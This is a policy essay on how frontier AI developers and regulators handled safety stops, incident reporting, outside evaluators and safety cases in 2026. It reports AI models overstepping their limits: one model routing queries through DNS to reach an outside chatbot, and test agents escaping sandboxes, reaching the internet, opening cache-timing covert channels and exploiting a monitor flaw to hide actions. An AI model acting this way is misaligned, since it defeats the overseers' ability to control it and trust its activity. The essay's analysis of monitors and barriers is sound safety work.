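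California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the Californian and European laws, includes procedures for investigating incidents and reporting them to outsiders.

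The Californian definition is narrow. It covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and the developer was not testing for that behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it could count only as deception. A similar definition in aviation law would not have covered the United crew's near miss in 1974.

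The EU duty has a different gap, because it applies to models on the European market. OpenAI (2026) described the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face attack as an internal research prototype, so it is unclear whether the company had to report that model's part in the attack.

The public can't tell how many reports developers have filed because California keeps the reports out of public records and will publish only an anonymized yearly summary, starting in 2027. Most of the useful information so far has come from voluntary accounts. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This helps those organizations, but it doesn't give laboratories a system for learning from each other's close calls.

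### Who stopped the models in 2026

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then restored access one workload at a time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, attributes a broader slowdown to the attack and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's Critical threshold for cyberattack capability. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when the post appeared. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

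OpenAI also adopted a rule for future stops. If its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the staff on call have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, as the Drell panel had recommended for warheads.

The stopping procedure soon failed. On September 20 an internal research model was trying to identify the author of a blog post, and its search tool returned nothing useful. The model found that the service that translates website names into network addresses would forward its queries to the outside world, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes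 and a person began reviewing it shortly afterwards. But the run did not stop automatically as planned, and staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later.

OpenAI then paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, during which it had teams of agents attack its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's finding that the agents escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, improved its shutdown systems and resumed training on October 1. Its frontier models now train without live internet access, using a stored copy of web pages instead. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI has not said what improvements would justify reconnecting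 them.

The September pause resembles the grounding after the Alaska Airlines accident, because a minor event with no known victims was enough to stop a whole class of activity. The August slowdown came only after a serious attack on another company.

On August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported that it had also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By then it had found that its models had broken into real organizations during a partner's tests.

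In each case the developer chose the trigger, the scope of the pause and the conditions for starting again. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require developers to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but this power covers models on the market, not a training run in California. California's law allows fines for violations but does not let officials stop a training run.

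### Outsiders inside the laboratories

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, researchers from independent organizations who work inside a developer and use its systems. OpenAI had already tried this on a small scale from July 21 to August 11, with one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information from it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI says it has repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards,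 but the evaluators have not verified the repairs.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff almost the same access as its own risk team, as well as company computers and office space. It kept no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, an article on a Japanese news site. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubted that six people could audit a leading AI laboratory and compared them with the teams of examiners who work permanently inside large banks. He expected the evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents and recommended treating the arrangement as a pilot.

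Even when evaluators have good access, the public may not be able to check their results. In a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster, which would make the risks worse. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Nuclear officials restricted analyses of unauthorized launches for a comparable reason, since the analyses could have served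 as instructions.

The same assessment raised the question of who decides when a company has crossed its own threshold. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic seemed to have already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic wrote that threshold, and McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood. Walske's limits, by contrast, came from the customer rather than the builder.

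On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of organizations but thought the terms fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that developers could argue that their models at the time were too weak to cause a catastrophe. For much more dangerous systems, developers would have to argue that their safeguards worked or that the system would not use its capabilities to cause one. OpenAI can hardly argue that Astra is too weak to be dangerous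 in cybersecurity, so it has to rely on safeguards and alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposes requiring developers to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on a Chinese financial news site, describes the review process. The training team must answer a dissenting report in which another employee looks for gaps in the argument. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each can veto the run. The run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.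 If somebody discovers a flaw that might invalidate the case, OpenAI must start a plan to pause every affected run.

This is the closest AI equivalent to the nuclear rule that approval must come before custody. But the vetoes belong to executives of the company that wants the model, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) partly closed the deployment gap by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

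Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies have borrowed terms such as "safety case" while choosing for themselves how much risk is tolerable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who thought that technologists in a democracy should measure risks and let others decide which to accept. The objection fits OpenAI's guidelines well, since the company does not appear to have set a tolerable probability for events such as an agent escaping during training.

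Khlaaf and Myers West are too generous to the nuclear precedent, though. They describe American risk thresholds as largely the product of broad democratic deliberation, but the limits on accidental detonation came in a letter from the chairman of a Pentagon committee. The arsenal did have a demanding customer that could impose limits on its supplier, a power that an ordinary buyer of AI services lacks.

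| | Nuclear arsenal | Commercial aviation | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people count | Probability of detonation per weapon lifetime and per accident | Accidents per million departures | Attack success rates, refusals and flagged runs, with no common unit |
| What evidence justifies use | Component tests, arguments for independence, safety studies | Certification, then the record in service | Developers' own tests and reviews, some outside assessment, early safety cases for training |
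| What triggers a stop | Missing approval, a significant modification, an accident | An accident or an unsafe condition in an aircraft type | A serious incident, a monitoring alert, a capability threshold |
| Who can order it | The President, the Secretary of Defense and the armed services | Regulators, as well as airlines for their own fleets | The developer, and the European Commission for models on the EU market |
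| How lessons spread | Classified studies, for those with a need to know | Confidential reports, public investigations, binding directives | Company accounts, redacted assessments, notices to affected organizations |

### Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Neither established system suits an AI agent that drafts thousands of emails and occasionally moves money, but a developer can manage each kind of action differently. Trial and error under close monitoring is reasonable where mistakes are frequent and reversible, while actions whose mistakes can't be undone should have independent barriers in place before their first use.

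Suppose an agent handles 10,000 customer orders a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong. If staff take two days to notice and stop the fault, the agent will have produced about 20 bad orders. If a clerk can correct each one for $50, the errors cost $1,000. Suppose instead that the same agent, with the same error rate, sends payments of $50,000 that nobody can recover. The errors then cost $1 million. If a single mistake could cause a disaster, detecting failures faster wouldn't help, because the first one would do the damage.

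The company could add two barriers to the payments, such as a fixed list of approved recipients and a staff phone call to the recipient. If testers try 300 times to get a false payment past each barrier and always fail, the zero-failure bound puts each barrier's miss rate below 1%. If the barriers fail independently, false payments get past both less than about one time in 10,000. Combined with the agent's own error rate, this gives one lost payment in 10 million, or about one every 1,000 days at this volume. Constant use still produces a loss eventually, but the company can now afford it.

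Whether a mistake can be reversed also depends on how many happen at once. A help desk can fix one wrongly reset password in ten minutes. If an agent wrongly resets a million passwords overnight, 200 people working eight hours a day would need more than 100 working days to fix them. A limit of 1,000 resets an hour would keep the number of mistakes within what the staff could fix. Such limits are a cheap barrier that makes some otherwise irreversible failures manageable.

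Aviation already combines the approaches this way, requiring certification before passengers board and learning from reports afterwards. OpenAI's new process sorts mainly by stage of development, from research to internal use to public release. This is sensible but incomplete. A released coding agent may edit a draft one minute and delete a customer's only database the next, so the barrier has to apply to the deletion as well as the release.

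Some cases do not fit the rule neatly. Chatbots often talk with suicidal people, and a death is irreversible. Referrals to a crisis line and other barriers help, but nobody can block every harmful sentence, and cutting off the conversation may itself do harm. A developer therefore needs to use trial and error in simulated conversations, set strict limits in real ones, and publish its failure rates.

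### Unknown failure modes

Sorting actions by reversibility requires knowing what they can do. Before September 20, 2026, a developer might reasonably have classed a website-name lookup as harmless, but OpenAI's model used one to exchange messages with the outside world. During the later tests, agents also found a way to communicate by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load.

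Warhead designers addressed the same difficulty with a barrier against electrical energy from any source. The equivalent for an AI agent is to block every connection not on an approved list and to treat any unexplained connection as a reason to stop. OpenAI has since limited DNS lookups to approved domains and added blocks in two independent layers. Such a barrier handles unforeseen attacks better than a list of forbidden actions, but it protects only the channels it covers.

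*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommends several layers of defence so that developers do not depend entirely on any one of them. It cites Goldsboro as a warning against relying on a handful of safeguards, but the safeguards there were also not independent of one another.

### Safeguards that share the agent's faults

Developers increasingly use AI systems to watch other AI systems. OpenAI expects that models will soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. Its automated investigators already examine agents' actions and reasoning, and it estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work being watched.

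Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden action once in 1,000 tasks and its monitor misses 1% of forbidden actions. If the failures are independent, one forbidden action gets through in every 100,000 tasks. If the monitor is a related model that accepts the same mistaken reasoning half the time, one gets through in every 2,000. Testers would miss this difference if they measured the monitor only on ordinary examples of misbehaviour, so they would have to test it on cases where this particular agent goes wrong.

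At least one barrier for irreversible actions should therefore work without a model's judgment. It could be a physical disconnection, a mandatory delay or a person who must approve the action and can see more than the agent's summary. Such barriers can also fail. OpenAI's agents, for example, escaped from virtual machines, which are supposed to isolate programs from the host computer. But a flaw in a virtual machine and a monitor's poor judgment are different kinds of fault, so a single cause is less likely to defeat both.

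Banning AI from safety work would be a mistake. OpenAI's agents found flaws that its staff had missed, including a bug in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. It is safer to use a model to look for weaknesses, which can only add to what the engineers know, than to use it as the last barrier, where its failure can lead to disaster.

### Competition and delay

OpenAI wrote that its new security measures had been very costly and had delayed its research. If METR is right that Anthropic is advancing about twice as fast as before, an 11-day pause now loses about as much progress as the company used to make in three weeks. A company that stops alone may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't. Hatz describes a model in which technology races are especially dangerous when competitors are closely matched. In that model, investment in safety can even increase the risk by encouraging companies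 to release immature systems sooner.

This objection is strong against long, general pauses but weaker against the rule about irreversible actions, which lets most work continue. But the irreversible actions may be the most profitable, since customers will pay more for an agent that can complete a purchase than for one that has to ask. Government ownership does not remove the competitive pressure. The United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air for years after officials knew what a crash could do, because it was competing with the Soviet Union.

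The events of 2026 are mixed evidence. OpenAI did pause, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz judged that this left Anthropic with a clear lead and suggested that Anthropic use it to delay its own next large models. However, the pauses were short, and they followed embarrassing incidents that probably made them easier to justify to investors and staff.

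Shared rules would reduce the penalty for stopping. In September, Lehane wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that OpenAI supports mandatory national safety requirements. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, describes a further proposal that developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards at each agreed capability level. It does not specify where the levels would be or how a developer would pass the check.

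A standards body run by the companies could at least agree on a common definition of a close call and pass reports between laboratories, since none of them would lose much by it. Issuing orders to stop would be harder, because every member would know that it might receive the next one. The FAA, which does not compete with the airlines, can ground an aircraft type at every American airline on the same day.
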